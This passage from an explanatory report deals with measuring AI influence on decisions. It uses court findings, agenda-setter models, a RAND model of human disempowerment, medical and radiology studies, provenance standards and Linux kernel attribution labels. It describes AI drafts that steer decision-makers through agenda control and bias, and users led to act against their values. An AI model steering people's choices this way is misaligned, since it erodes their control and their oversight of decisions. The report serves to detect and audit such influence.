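The precedent only partly matches AI drafting, because prosecutors openly argue for one side. A judge therefore has an obvious reason to distrust their draft and compare it with the defense's. The director has no such obvious reason to distrust a chatbot's proposal.

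### Cosmetic editing

In 16 of the 183 Harris County sets that judges adopted in full, the final document looked different from the proposal, but only because judges or others had changed such things as the title or the order of the findings. An analyst who looked for unchanged headings would have missed all 16.

The findings in Dexter Johnson's case were titled "The Trial Court's Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law". The text matched the prosecutors' proposal line by line, including its unusual font and a numbering mistake, but lacked the prosecutor's signature block. Steiker and colleagues could not tell whether the judge had changed the heading or the prosecutor had supplied a clean copy. The new title made the findings look like the court's own work, whether or not anyone intended that.

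In another case, a judge rearranged many of the prosecutors' 228 findings and repeated two of them, which brought the total to 232. Levenshtein distance counts each moved finding as a deletion and an insertion, so the distance could be large even though the judge added nothing new. Translation edit rate would give a lower figure, and a comparison by clause would show that every finding came from the prosecution.

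Steven Butler's case shows how small edits can take the place of a new decision. A court rejected his claim of intellectual disability, relying heavily on a psychologist, George Denkowski. The state board later disciplined Denkowski, and he agreed to stop evaluating death-row prisoners for intellectual disability. A higher court then gave the trial court a chance to reconsider.

The trial judge asked only the prosecution for new findings and signed them without changes. In the new findings, the word "credible" was gone from at least 19 descriptions of Denkowski's affidavit, and two conclusions no longer cited it, but the result was the same. The deletions seem to concern an important question, whether the court should believe the witness, but coding the edits by their effect on the decision would show no change.

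Organizations could encourage cosmetic editing if they treated edit distance as proof of human review. Suppose the transport department required a normalized distance of at least 0.2 before the director could sign an AI draft. A hurried planner could ask the chatbot to paraphrase its own proposal, and the distance might approach 1.0 although nobody had changed or even read the text. An honest planner who rewrote the same draft in plain English could get the same score, so a high distance with no substantive edits doesn't prove that anyone faked a review either.

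## What the figures show about who sets the agenda

A department could measure all three indicators perfectly and might still not know who had set its agenda, because the same figures can come from a drafter who helps the director get what he wants or from one who leads him away from it.

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) gives a simple model that explains why. One person or group, the *setter*, makes a single proposal. Voters can accept it or keep the *status quo*, whatever happens if they reject it. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind officials such as school superintendents, who put budgets to local voters and may sincerely believe their service deserves more money than the voters would choose.

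### One proposal, take it or leave it

Suppose the invented city has no bus lanes. Its transport director wants 5 km of them and dislikes each extra kilometer as much as each missing one. An ambitious drafter wants 12 km and knows the director's goal. The drafter may put one proposal in the memo, and the director can only accept or refuse it.

1. If the director refuses, the city keeps 0 km, which is 5 km short of his goal.
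2. A 12 km plan is 7 km over his goal, so he would refuse it.
3. A 10 km plan is 5 km over, exactly as bad as having no lanes. The model counts a tie as acceptance, so he accepts.
4. The drafter therefore proposes 10 km, the plan closest to 12 km that the director will accept.

A like-minded drafter also wants 5 km and proposes it, and the director accepts that as well. If both proposals are AI drafts, the indicators are identical, because in each case the director adopts an AI draft, takes the first option he sees and edits nothing. But the ambitious drafter has doubled the length of the lanes, while the like-minded drafter has only saved the director some work.

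An AI system doesn't need a goal of its own to have a similar effect. Its training or the planner's prompt could bias its proposals toward longer lanes, although an accidental bias would rarely produce exactly the longest lane the director accepts.

The ambitious drafter's advantage also depends on what the city already has. If there are 4 km of lanes, refusing leaves the director only 1 km short, so he accepts nothing above 6 km. If there are 5 km, he refuses any extension. Romer and Rosenthal prove more generally that, as long as the status quo is below what the median voter wants, raising it never increases the spending that voters approve. The exact distances here assume that the director dislikes extra and missing kilometers equally, which their proof doesn't require. If he disliked extra kilometers twice as much as missing ones, the drafter in the city without lanes could get only 7.5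 km.

Acceptance doesn't even show that anyone likes the size of a plan. In another of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, three voters decide whether to replace an old bridge. The highway department wants the largest possible budget, and the worse the old bridge is, the more the department can spend on the new one. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority approves a cost that all three voters consider too high.

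Real budgets provide some evidence for this. Before 1987, an Oregon school district whose voters rejected its budget often fell back to zero or very low spending. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" let districts fall back to at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, find that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

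A setter who can propose repeatedly may be even more powerful. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, model a setter who fits each proposal to the policy that earlier votes have put in place. If the possible policies are varied enough, she always gets her favorite outcome, whatever the initial status quo. This result is about legislatures, where each proposal can win a different majority, whereas the invented director decides alone and can refuse anything he likes less than what the city already has.

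### When the director can amend

If the director can change the number freely, he changes 10 km to 5 km, and the ambitious drafter gains nothing from writing the proposal. But amendments usually take some effort. The engineers have to redraw the route, and the memo comes back a month later.

Suppose the director wants 5 km of lanes and finds amending a plan about as bad as having 2 km too many. He then accepts any plan up to 7 km unchanged, so the ambitious drafter proposes 7 km. A like-minded drafter who misjudges what the director wants proposes 8 km. That is 3 km too long, so the director amends it to 5 km.

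| Drafter's goal (invented) | Existing lanes | Can the director amend? | Proposed | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 km | None | No | 10 km | 10 km |
| 5 km | None | No | 5 km | 5 km |
| 12 km | 4 km | No | 6 km | 6 km |
| 12 km | None | Yes, with effort | 7 km | 7 km |
| 5 km, but guesses 8 km | None | Yes, with effort | 8 km | 5 km |

The only edit in the table is to a draft by someone who shared the director's goal. An analyst who took heavy editing as a sign of disagreement would conclude that this drafter disagreed with the director and that the director trusted the ambitious drafter.

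An option that nobody adopts can also limit the drafter. Suppose the director can't amend, but a staff member adds a 3 km plan to the memo. That plan is 2 km short of his goal, so he would reject any plan that overshoots it by more than 2 km. The ambitious drafter can now get at most 7 km instead of 10 km. The AI-drafted share is still 100%, although the staff plan shortened the lanes by 3 km.

Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, lists what one must specify to predict the outcome of such a process, including the preferences of the setter and the voters, the rules, whether voters look ahead, and what everyone knows. He also says that the original model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics, so one should not expect a real department to follow the table. The indicators, however, contain no information about preferences, which are the only difference between the ambitious and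 the like-minded drafter.

### Counting who can decide

RAND's model of lost human agency starts with the people and AI systems that have the power to decide. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people lose influence. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people take part in decisions. In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems gain the power to decide. In *AI agenda control*, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

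The model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a group whose members can settle the outcome if they agree. It is *minimal* if losing any one member would take away this power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

For example, if five people decide by majority vote, any three of them form a minimal coalition, so there are ten possible minimal coalitions. The table applies each of the three routes to this invented committee.

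| Who votes (invented) | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Coalitions with no AI member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Three people | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Three people and two AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Five people, on options an AI system drafted | 10 | 3 | 10 |

The last row is the same as the first because vote counts don't measure agenda control. Provenance could help an analyst account for it. If an option can reach the committee only when the AI system drafts it, the analyst could count the system as a member of every coalition behind that option. There would still be ten minimal coalitions, but each would have four members, including the AI system.

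Provenance shows who drafted an option, but whether a coalition is decisive depends on who could have drafted it. If an AI system drafted a bus lane proposal that a planner would otherwise have made the next day, the committee could have adopted the bus lane without the AI system.

Moon and Boudreaux also identify a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The invented transport department has already reached this state if only signatures count, because the director signs everything himself. The end state becomes worrying when the single coalition consists of AI systems, or when the person in it can only approve what AI systems supply. This is one reason to record the members of each coalition as well as the number of coalitions.

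Moon and Boudreaux recommend following these measures over time because no single step toward losing control has to look catastrophic. They also want organizations to check whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the expertise to do so. In RAND's interview, Boudreaux suggests simpler warning signs, including how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task a system handles.

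### When adoption helps people

A high AI-drafted share may be good news. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes many proposed measures for not distinguishing between uses of AI that empower people and uses that disempower them. Its example is that people would not necessarily be disempowered in any important sense if everyone used AI to write all their code. In the invented department, AI drafts may let planners work out options they never had time for, and the director may finally be getting the streets he wanted.

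The best reply is to accept this and use the figures to decide where to look more closely. The post suggests combining adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with the people who use the AI. It also proposes asking people whether they feel disempowered, testing whether they can predict what a system will do, and sending them cases they should reject to see whether they notice. Testing prediction matters because people can have formal control without real power. The post gives the example of a remote control for the universe, which would not make you powerful if nobody had told you what the buttons did.

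The transport department could run such a test with little effort. Before opening the chat, the planner writes down which remedies she expects the system to suggest and which she expects it to leave out. If she is usually right, she can correct for what it tends to favor or omit. Otherwise, choosing among its suggestions gives her less control over the decision than it seems to.

These remedies have their own problems. A sincere self-report can establish little, as with the recruiters who insisted that hiring decisions were theirs. One reader of the post replied that planted cases will mostly test failures that are easy to specify. They may miss institutional problems, such as an overseer who spots an error but keeps quiet because of liability.

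In the bus lane model, the director dislikes the 10 km plan and having no plan equally, so he could honestly say that the plan had not left him worse off than no plan. But a like-minded drafter would have given him exactly what he wanted. Whether a draft empowered him therefore depends on his own goal as well as on what would have happened without the draft.

### Withholding drafts at random

The *no-AI outcome* is the decision the same people would have made without AI. Nobody can observe it for a decision in which people used an AI draft, but a department can estimate it for a group of decisions by withholding AI drafts from some of them at random.

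Suppose a computer picks 50 of the invented department's 100 decisions, and staff prepare those memos without AI. Streets differ, so the department needs an outcome it can compare across decisions, such as whether the adopted option keeps all the parking spaces. If 30 of the 50 decisions made with AI drafts keep all the spaces, compared with 20 of the 50 made without them, the drafts seem to raise the share from 40% to 60%. With so few decisions, the 95% margin of error is about 19 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 40 points. The comparison also can't identify which decisions the drafts changed.

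Studies need to randomly assign who gets a draft to isolate the draft's effect on the reply. In the Groningen hospital study by Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues, replies that kept a substantial part of the AI draft were longer than replies begun on a blank page. The drafts may have made clinicians write more, or clinicians may have preferred the drafts for questions that needed a longer answer. Replies begun on a blank page were also exposed to AI influence, because the software showed clinicians the draft before they chose how to begin.

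Randomization doesn't solve every problem. A planner who has read AI drafts for other streets may reuse their ideas in a memo she writes without AI, which would make the effect look too small. A planner who has relied on chatbots for years may also be out of practice, so the trial would estimate what she would do without AI today, which may be worse than what she would have done if she had never used it.

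### Having people write first

A planner can instead write down her own option before she sees any AI draft. Boudreaux says he does something similar, setting out his ideas before he asks a model anything because he worries that he'll tend to accept whatever it gives him.

In a hypothetical trial covering 20 more decisions, the department's staff write and save the option they would recommend before asking the AI system for drafts. They then prepare the memo as usual.

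| What the director adopted (invented) | Decisions |
|---|---|
| An AI-drafted option that matched what staff had already written | 9 |
| An AI-drafted option that differed from what staff had written | 8 |
| The staff's own option | 3 |

The AI drafted the adopted option in 17 of the 20 decisions (85%), but in nine of those 17 staff had already reached the same option. The AI draft therefore displaced the staff's choice in at most eight decisions (40%). With only 20 decisions, that figure could be anywhere from about 22% to 61% for similar decisions in general.

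The 40% is an upper limit because the AI draft may not have been the reason in all eight cases. The director might have turned down the staff's option anyway, or the planner might have thought of something better by the time she finished the memo. The percentage also depends on what the department counts as a match. If a 5 km lane and a 6 km lane count as the same option, there will be more matches.

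However, eight is a limit only on how often the AI replaced the staff's choice of option, and the AI could also have changed outcomes without changing the option. In the nine matching decisions, the director might have approved an idea because of the AI system's polished argument, but would have refused it in the planner's own rough version.

Writing first may also change the choice. A planner who has committed herself to an option may defend it longer than she otherwise would, or the exercise may make her think harder and find a better one. Either could lower the AI-drafted share compared with ordinary work. But if she knows that AI drafts are coming, she may write something quickly just to get it over with. Her option would then be a poor guide to what she would have recommended without AI, and the trial would undercount matches.

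The department could test for these effects by having staff write first in a random half of decisions and go straight to the AI drafts in the rest. If writing first changed the choice, the AI-drafted share would differ between the halves. The trial's share of 85% is close to the previous year's 84%, but this is weak reassurance because 85% in only 20 decisions is compatible with an underlying share anywhere from about 64% to 95%.

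### How drafts change what people write

*The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of design with doctors. In 2023, six radiation oncologists in Boston answered questions from imaginary cancer patients as they normally would. They then edited GPT-4's replies until these were clinically acceptable. Each doctor handled 26 messages in each stage.

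The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the AI drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. Chen and colleagues sorted the contents of all the replies into ten categories. In content, the edited drafts differed significantly from the doctors' own replies, but not from the AI drafts. On their own, doctors more often told patients to come in for an examination, urgently or otherwise, or explained what they would do next. The AI drafts contained more education, more advice on what patients could do for themselves, and more instructions on what to do if things got worse.

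The doctors also agreed with one another more when they used the drafts, with average kappa rising from 0.10 for handwritten replies to 0.52 for edited drafts. One would expect this if different doctors adopted the same draft, though an administrator could also welcome it as better consistency. Chen and colleagues suspect that doctors adopted the AI's assessment instead of using its words to express their own.

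That is plausible but not certain. The instructions called for a clinically acceptable reply, and a doctor can accept advice she would not have bothered to type. Much of the extra text may have stayed because it was harmless and already there. The missing instructions to come in are more worrying, because they concern what the patient should do. The doctors judged that the AI draft risked severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%) and death in one, mostly because it got the urgency of the problem wrong or conveyed it badly.

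Doctors may be more selective in real practice. In a study of 10,679 replies, which Hu and colleagues summarize, one physician kept a draft's pleasantries but dropped its offer of a new prescription. The study compared physicians who had immediate access to AI drafts with others who received access later or not at all, and access was associated with significantly longer replies, as in Boston. The Boston study involved only six doctors and no real patients, so it is better evidence that drafts can change a reply's content than of how often they do.

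Mammograms provide a clearer test because each has a correct rating. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

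So a wrong suggestion can lead even experts away from a judgment they were probably capable of making. However, the comparison covers only correct and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion. Choosing a category for an X-ray is also much simpler than choosing a transport policy, and there is no answer key for checking the director's choice.

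### Rating what people hand over

People's conversations with AI may show whether they asked for help with a decision or handed it over. *Who's in Charge?* used the language model Claude Opus 4.5 to rate about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The ratings covered *disempowerment potential*, meaning features that could lead users to believe false things or to judge and act against their own values.

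Two of the study's scales concern delegation. The scale for value judgments goes from "none", where the AI helps users clarify what matters to them, to "severe", where users systematically leave moral judgments to it and may say things like "I only trust your ethical guidance". On the scale for actions, "severe" means that users outsource many decisions across different parts of their lives.

Anthropic found severe cases in roughly 1 in 2,100 conversations for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases appeared at rates between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

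Software is also where AI does an especially large share of the work. This supports the LessWrong post's objection, since people can adopt a lot of AI output without handing over their values. But the rate for software is low partly because the researchers screened out purely technical conversations as irrelevant. A technical choice, such as a bank's cutoff for loans, can still involve a value judgment that nobody in the conversation mentions.

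The study distinguishes disempowerment from deference and from changes in behavior. A patient who follows a doctor's advice is not disempowered if the advice serves what the patient cares about. Identifying disempowerment therefore requires knowing people's real goals. As in the bus lane example, these seldom appear in the record, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They also found signs that people had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations, for example when users sent a message that Claude had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, since people who regret a decision may never tell the chatbot.

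The ratings are also less precise than they look. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be off by more than one level only when a human had chosen "severe".

Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values. This suggests that a person's approval when making a decision is poor evidence that the decision was their own.

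Similar ratings could distinguish between decisions that have the same values on the three indicators. Suppose two planners in the invented department each forward an AI-drafted proposal for a bus lane, and the director signs both unchanged. One planner asked the chatbot for ways to speed up buses without losing parking, then asked about the drawbacks of each. The other typed "What should we do about Mill Street?" and copied the answer. The indicators are the same for both decisions, but the second planner let the chatbot decide what the city should prioritize.

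## What an organization would have to record

The two hypothetical planners whose bus lane proposals produced identical figures differed only in what they typed to the chatbot. If the department deleted their chats, nobody could later tell which planner had let the chatbot set the city's priorities. Staff can't reconstruct most records like these afterwards, so an organization has to decide what to keep before it starts measuring.

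It can work backward from the measures and keep only what at least one of them needs:

| What to record | What nobody can work out without it |
|---|---|
| The problem as first stated, and who stated it | Whether the AI-drafted share is different when an AI system framed the problem |
| Prompts and system instructions | Who first used a phrase that appears in both the prompt and the draft, and so the AI-drafted share |
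| Model and version | Whether a change in any of the three indicators came from new software or from people |
| Every option drafted, including dropped ones, and who dropped them | Adoption rates for AI and staff drafts on the first list |
| The order shown, any label such as "recommended", and who set them | First-option acceptance rate |
| Any option a person wrote before seeing AI drafts | How often an AI draft may have displaced the staff's choice |
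| The option chosen, and who chose it | All three indicators |
| Each version of the text, with who requested and who typed each change | Edit distance |
| Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting | Whether people had grounds for accepting the first option |
| Time spent on the memo | Whether anyone could have read a draft that they adopted unedited |
| Stakes, rated before the choice | The AI-drafted share weighted by stakes |

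An organization would have to record the system instructions, the standing text that a developer or employer gives the model before a user types anything. An instruction such as "avoid proposals that remove parking" could keep an option off every list while a planner's own prompts looked neutral. The organization should also record why people accept options, not only why they reject them, because asking only for reasons to reject makes accepting easier.

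Software can save the prompts, model version, drafts, order and successive texts, but people have to supply the origin of the problem, the option written beforehand, the reasons and the stakes. The fields people fill in take the most staff time, and busy people will probably skip them or complete them carelessly.

### A complete record for Mill Street

In this version of the invented Mill Street decision, the planner works as before, except that she writes down her own option, the traffic ban, before she opens the chat.

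| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Problem | "Buses on Mill Street run late." The planner wrote this after reading an AI summary of passenger complaints |
| Option written beforehand | Ban through traffic while children arrive and leave. Saved March 3, 9:10 |
| Prompt and instructions | The problem, a budget ceiling, "the director dislikes losing parking spaces", and a request for seven options. Standard department instructions, version 4 |
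| Model | Chatbot, version 2.1 |
| AI drafts in the memo | Bus lane, traffic lights that favor buses, relocated stop |
| AI drafts the planner dropped | Bus bridge (cost), two other bus lanes (too similar), higher parking charges (the director would object) |
| Order shown | Bus lane, lights, stop, traffic ban. The chatbot set the order and the planner marked the bus lane "recommended" |
| Choice | Bus lane. The director chose it on March 10 |
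| Versions | AI draft of 120 words in four clauses. The director inserts "for twelve months". The lawyer adds a 40-word clause about deliveries. Adopted text of 163 words |
| Reasons | Bus lane: "cheap, and we can undo it". Lights: "helps at one junction only". Stop: "longer walk for pupils". Ban: "residents would need permits" |
| Time | The director had the memo open for 11 minutes |
| Stakes | Cost of 10,000. A second official rated the decision routine before the director saw the memo |

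From these entries, the department can work out what Mill Street adds to each measure:

- The AI-drafted share gains one decision in both the numerator and the denominator. A random pick from this memo would be an AI draft 75% of the time.
- The director adopted one of the three AI drafts in the memo, or one of the seven on the first list. He adopted none of the staff options, of which there was one at both stages.
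- The first-option acceptance rate also gains one in the numerator and one in the denominator, with a chance rate of 25%. Because the chatbot set the order, this decision belongs with the ranked memos and not the shuffled ones.
- The edit distance is 43 words, or 43/163 = 0.26 when normalized by the longer text. Both edits are substantive.
- The planner had written down a different option, so Mill Street counts as a decision in which an AI draft may have displaced the staff's choice.
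- The cost-weighted share gains 10,000 in both the numerator and the denominator.

The prompt doesn't mention a bus lane, so the department would record both the idea and the wording as the chatbot's. The time entry is only an upper limit, because the director could have left the memo open while he took a phone call.

### The W3C model of provenance

A table like this is readable, but another organization's software could not process it without knowing what each entry means. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has a general model for such records. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, build it from three types:

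- An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects. It can be a file, a car or an idea.
- An *activity* takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. Editing a file is an example.
- An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organization or running software.

Relations connect them. An activity *used* one entity and *generated* another, and an agent was *associated with* the activity. *Delegation* means that one agent acted on behalf of another. *Derivation* means that one entity came from an earlier one, and a *revision* is a derivation that keeps substantial content from the original. Part of the Mill Street record looks like this in the W3C's notation:

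```
agent(planner, [prov:type='prov:Person'])
agent(director, [prov:type='prov:Person'])
agent(lawyer, [prov:type='prov:Person'])
agent(chatbot, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent', ex:version="2.1"])
entity(prompt)
entity(laneDraft)
entity(laneTrial)
entity(laneAdopted)
activity(drafting, 2026-03-03T09:30:00, 2026-03-03T09:31:00)

wasAttributedTo(prompt, planner)
used(drafting, prompt)
wasGeneratedBy(laneDraft, drafting)
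wasAssociatedWith(drafting, chatbot)
actedOnBehalfOf(chatbot, planner, drafting)

wasDerivedFrom(laneTrial, laneDraft, [prov:type='prov:Revision'])
wasAttributedTo(laneTrial, director)
wasDerivedFrom(laneAdopted, laneTrial, [prov:type='prov:Revision'])
wasAttributedTo(laneAdopted, lawyer)
```

The newer entity comes first in a derivation, so the last four lines mean that the director revised the chatbot's draft and the lawyer revised the director's version. A program can follow these links from the adopted text back to the prompt. Tools such as the Python library prov can build these records, so departments don't have to write the notation by hand.

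The model can also represent dropped options. A *collection* is an entity with members, so the department could store the first list as a collection of eight options and the memo as a collection of four. The options missing from the memo are the ones the planner cut. The model's *invalidation* relation fits less well, because it is for things that cease to exist or expire, and the planner could still bring back a dropped option. Membership doesn't record order, so the department would have to add its own attribute for that, and others for reasons and stakes.

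The model can record an idea separately from its wording because an idea can be an entity. In the invented example of night buses on route 9, the record would list the official as the source of the idea and the chatbot as the source of the proposal, with a derivation linking the two.

A department can also record who made each provenance record by using a *bundle*, a named set of provenance statements that has its own provenance. Moreau and Missier illustrate this with two accounts of the same W3C document, one from its authors' perspective and one for auditors checking the publication process. The transport department could store the planner's account and the chat software's log as separate bundles, so an auditor could see where the two conflict.

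However, the model doesn't define when one thing derives from another. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint while making the picture, but one wouldn't normally say the picture derives from it. Similarly, if the planner reads seven AI drafts and then writes an eighth option, the log can show that she had the drafts open, but someone must still judge whether her option came from them. An organization can therefore use the model to record the result of its attribution rule, but it has to supply the rule itself.

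The model also doesn't specify how much responsibility each party has. In another of Moreau and Missier's examples, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university, and all of them are responsible in some way. Similarly, a chain from the chatbot to the planner to the director wouldn't show which of them had the most influence on Mill Street.

### Labels and traces in software

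Programmers have more practice with such records than people in most offices. Version-control systems such as Git store each change as a *commit*, with its author, date and a message. Git's "blame" command finds the commit that last touched a given line, but Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out that it doesn't show whether a human, an AI system or both made the change.

The remedy that takes the least effort is a label in the commit message. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have argued about one for more than a year. Gilbert (2025), in *[RFC PATCH] docs*, proposed a "Generated-by" label for changes that were substantially the work of a tool, and wanted the prompt in the message where possible. Linus Torvalds merged the kernel's policy on AI coding assistants in February 2026, according to its *History log*. The policy called instead for an "Assisted-by"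 label with the name of the tool and the version of the model, and did not call for the prompt.

In March, Van Assche (2026) reported that the kernel's checking software flagged the label. In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, wrote that the label gave AI companies free advertising and asked what anyone would do with such detailed information. He proposed replacing it with "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). In the mailing-list thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, one developer called the data "flawed at best" and wanted to abolish the label. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, replied that it was already useful for many changes in his parts of the kernel.

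Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the attribution labels before applying changes. An organization that adds fields to its decision memos could have the same problem, because people who don't know what a field is for may leave it blank or delete it. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer has a section on attribution and refers readers to separate guidelines on AI-generated content, so the developers may have moved the label or dropped it. It still forbids AI agents from signing off on a change and requires a human to sign off and take full responsibility for it.

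Several developers cared more about how someone had used AI than about which model they had used. Stoakes (2026) quotes Laurent Pinchart's impression that most people in the thread shared this view. In a reply to Corbet, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested adding the AI system's role, as in "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". Readers who saw "design" would at least know that AI had a part in choosing the approach, but not what other approaches it had offered.

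Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from the maker of the code editor Cursor, covers individual lines of code. For each file, a trace lists ranges of lines and can classify each range as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also name the tool and the model and link to the conversation that produced the code. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google Jules among the specification's supporters. In April 2026, Thoughtworks described the interest from software teams as early.

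Some details of the format would cause problems for a record of decisions:

- "Mixed" covers both AI code that a human edited and human code that an AI system edited. For the invented department, this would merge a chatbot's proposal that the director shortened with an official's proposal whose spelling the chatbot corrected.
- Line numbers refer to the file after the change, so a deleted passage has no lines to point to. If the director struck out a clause, a trace of this kind would have no range for it.
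- To find the origin of a line, a reader looks up the commit that last touched it and then the trace for that commit. If a programmer later changes only the spacing of an AI-written line, this search can lead to the programmer.
- The link to the conversation is optional. The shortest valid example states only that AI produced lines 1 to 50 of a file.

Suppose a programmer in the invented department asks an AI system for three ways to store passenger complaints. She picks one, and the system writes 400 lines of code. A kernel label would show that AI helped. Agent Trace would show which lines the system wrote and could name the model. Neither has a dedicated field to record which two designs she rejected or that she set the task. A reader may find both in the conversation, if the trace links to it and someone has kept it.

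Other proposals would record more of the process. A draft schema by Birkholz and Heldt (2026) records the code an agent produced along with a replay of the session, including messages, tool calls and reasoning. In the forum discussion *A local-first notebook for AI workflows that need an execution trail*, a developer suggests storing specifications, reviews and the decisions that led to the code in a separate record that Agent Trace could link to. That separate record is close to what the transport department needs, because it would store the design choice apart from the code that implements it.

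Logging rejected suggestions is technically feasible for ordinary writing. The editor that Zhang and colleagues built for their study recorded each request for a suggestion, whether the writer accepted or ignored it, the time, and later edits. From this log, they estimated that about 28% to 30% of the final text came from the AI. Nobody could have made this estimate from the finished text, because accepted suggestions turned from gray to black, the color of the writer's own words. But each suggestion was at most a sentence long, and the log would not show who had the idea for a whole proposal.

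### What no record will contain

A log covers only the systems that write to it. AlgorithmWatch cites research that found widespread "autonomous and often undocumented" use of generative AI among public officials. Wildberger's ministry didn't count his daily chatbot sessions as use in his role as minister, so a ministry's log could omit them even if it recorded everything its rules required.

If the invented department counts every option without a chat as staff work, unofficial AI use will make the AI-drafted share too low. Coding the origin as unknown unless the planner confirms that she used no outside tool is better, but if the department punishes outside use, planners have a reason to lie. An anonymous survey might get more honest answers, though nobody could match them to particular decisions. If the survey suggested that staff had used an outside chatbot to write a quarter of their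 own options, about 4 of the 16 staff drafts that the director adopted would be AI drafts, and the share would be about 88% instead of 84%, assuming the director adopted these options as often as other staff drafts.

People also pass on ideas in conversation. A planner might get the idea for a bus lane from a chatbot and mention it at lunch to a colleague, who proposes it a month later as his own. The W3C model can represent this as *communication*, a relation in which one activity uses something unspecified that another produced. But someone has to enter the relation, and the colleague may not know that the idea came from a chatbot or may have forgotten the conversation.

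An editor that logs keystrokes can't detect an AI sentence that the planner retypes by hand. Comparing the memo with the saved chat would catch it if she had used the department's own chatbot, but neither method would work if she had copied it from another chatbot on her phone. An organization can miss fewer of these sentences by using both methods, and probably also by providing an official chatbot good enough that staff have little reason to use another.

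### Cost, surveillance and candor

The record that takes the least effort is a short note. AlgorithmWatch ends its article on chatbots in government with one, explaining that one author used AI for research, argument and writing, while the other used it only at the end to check for problems and omissions. The second author also had the last word when they disagreed about framing. Such a note takes a few minutes to write and records something that Agent Trace has no field for, but nobody could compute any of the three indicators from it.

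A full record takes more time. If the fields that people must fill in take 20 minutes per decision, the invented department would spend about 33 hours a year on its 100 decisions, which may be manageable. An agency with 10,000 decisions a year would spend more than 3,300 hours, roughly the work of two full-time employees.

Sampling can reduce this. The department could let software save its fields for every decision and ask people to complete the rest only for all 10 major decisions and a random 18 of the 90 routine ones. These 28 records would take a little over nine hours, but estimates for routine decisions would be less precise. If AI drafts may have displaced the staff's choice in 40% of routine decisions, an estimate from 18 records would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Pooling three years of samples would reduce it to about 12.

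The planner has to know in advance when she should write her own option first. It is better if she doesn't know which decisions the department will later check for reasons and edits, since she might take more care over those.

A manager could use the same records to monitor staff and review their performance, since reading times and rejected drafts show who works slowly and whose proposals never succeed. Publishing only totals would normally protect individuals, but this department has one director, so its first-option acceptance rate is his own. He might start rejecting good first options to look independent. The department could agree with its staff beforehand that nobody will use the records to assess them, and have someone outside the chain of command hold the logs.

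People may also write less frankly when they expect others to read their prompts. *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain ChatGPT prompts written by Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary. AlgorithmWatch describes them as relatively simple questions, including one about which podcasts to appear on. Even so, an official who heard of the request might keep half-formed ideas out of an official chatbot. The Mill Street planner might leave out her remark that the director dislikes losing parking spaces if he could read it. The chatbot would then draft different options, so the logging would have changed the process it was meant to measure. Or she might use a chatbot on her phone instead, and the department would have no record of the chat.

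Short retention and restricted access may therefore produce more complete records than a permanent archive that every manager can open. The department could keep all chats for three months after a decision, code its sample, and delete the rest, as far as the law allows. It could keep the drafts and adopted texts longer, since these contain fewer candid remarks, and use them to recalculate edit distances years later. But without the prompts, it could not check which phrases the planner had typed first, so it could not apply a new attribution rule to earlier years.

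Zhang and colleagues recommend similar protections for the writing samples that personalized AI tools collect, including minimal collection, clear retention policies and a way for users to delete their data. User deletion would be unsuitable for decision records, because a planner could delete the chats that showed how much the AI had contributed.

Restricted access also makes it harder for outsiders to check an organization's claims. An independent auditor could read the raw logs and publish only counts and coding rules. This would protect candor better than opening the files, and would be more credible than a department reporting on itself. AlgorithmWatch argues that whether documentation changes behavior or just creates paperwork depends on whether people use the records. If nobody reads the sampled records, the department would do better not to spend nine hours on them.

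## Which drafts and logs are kept today

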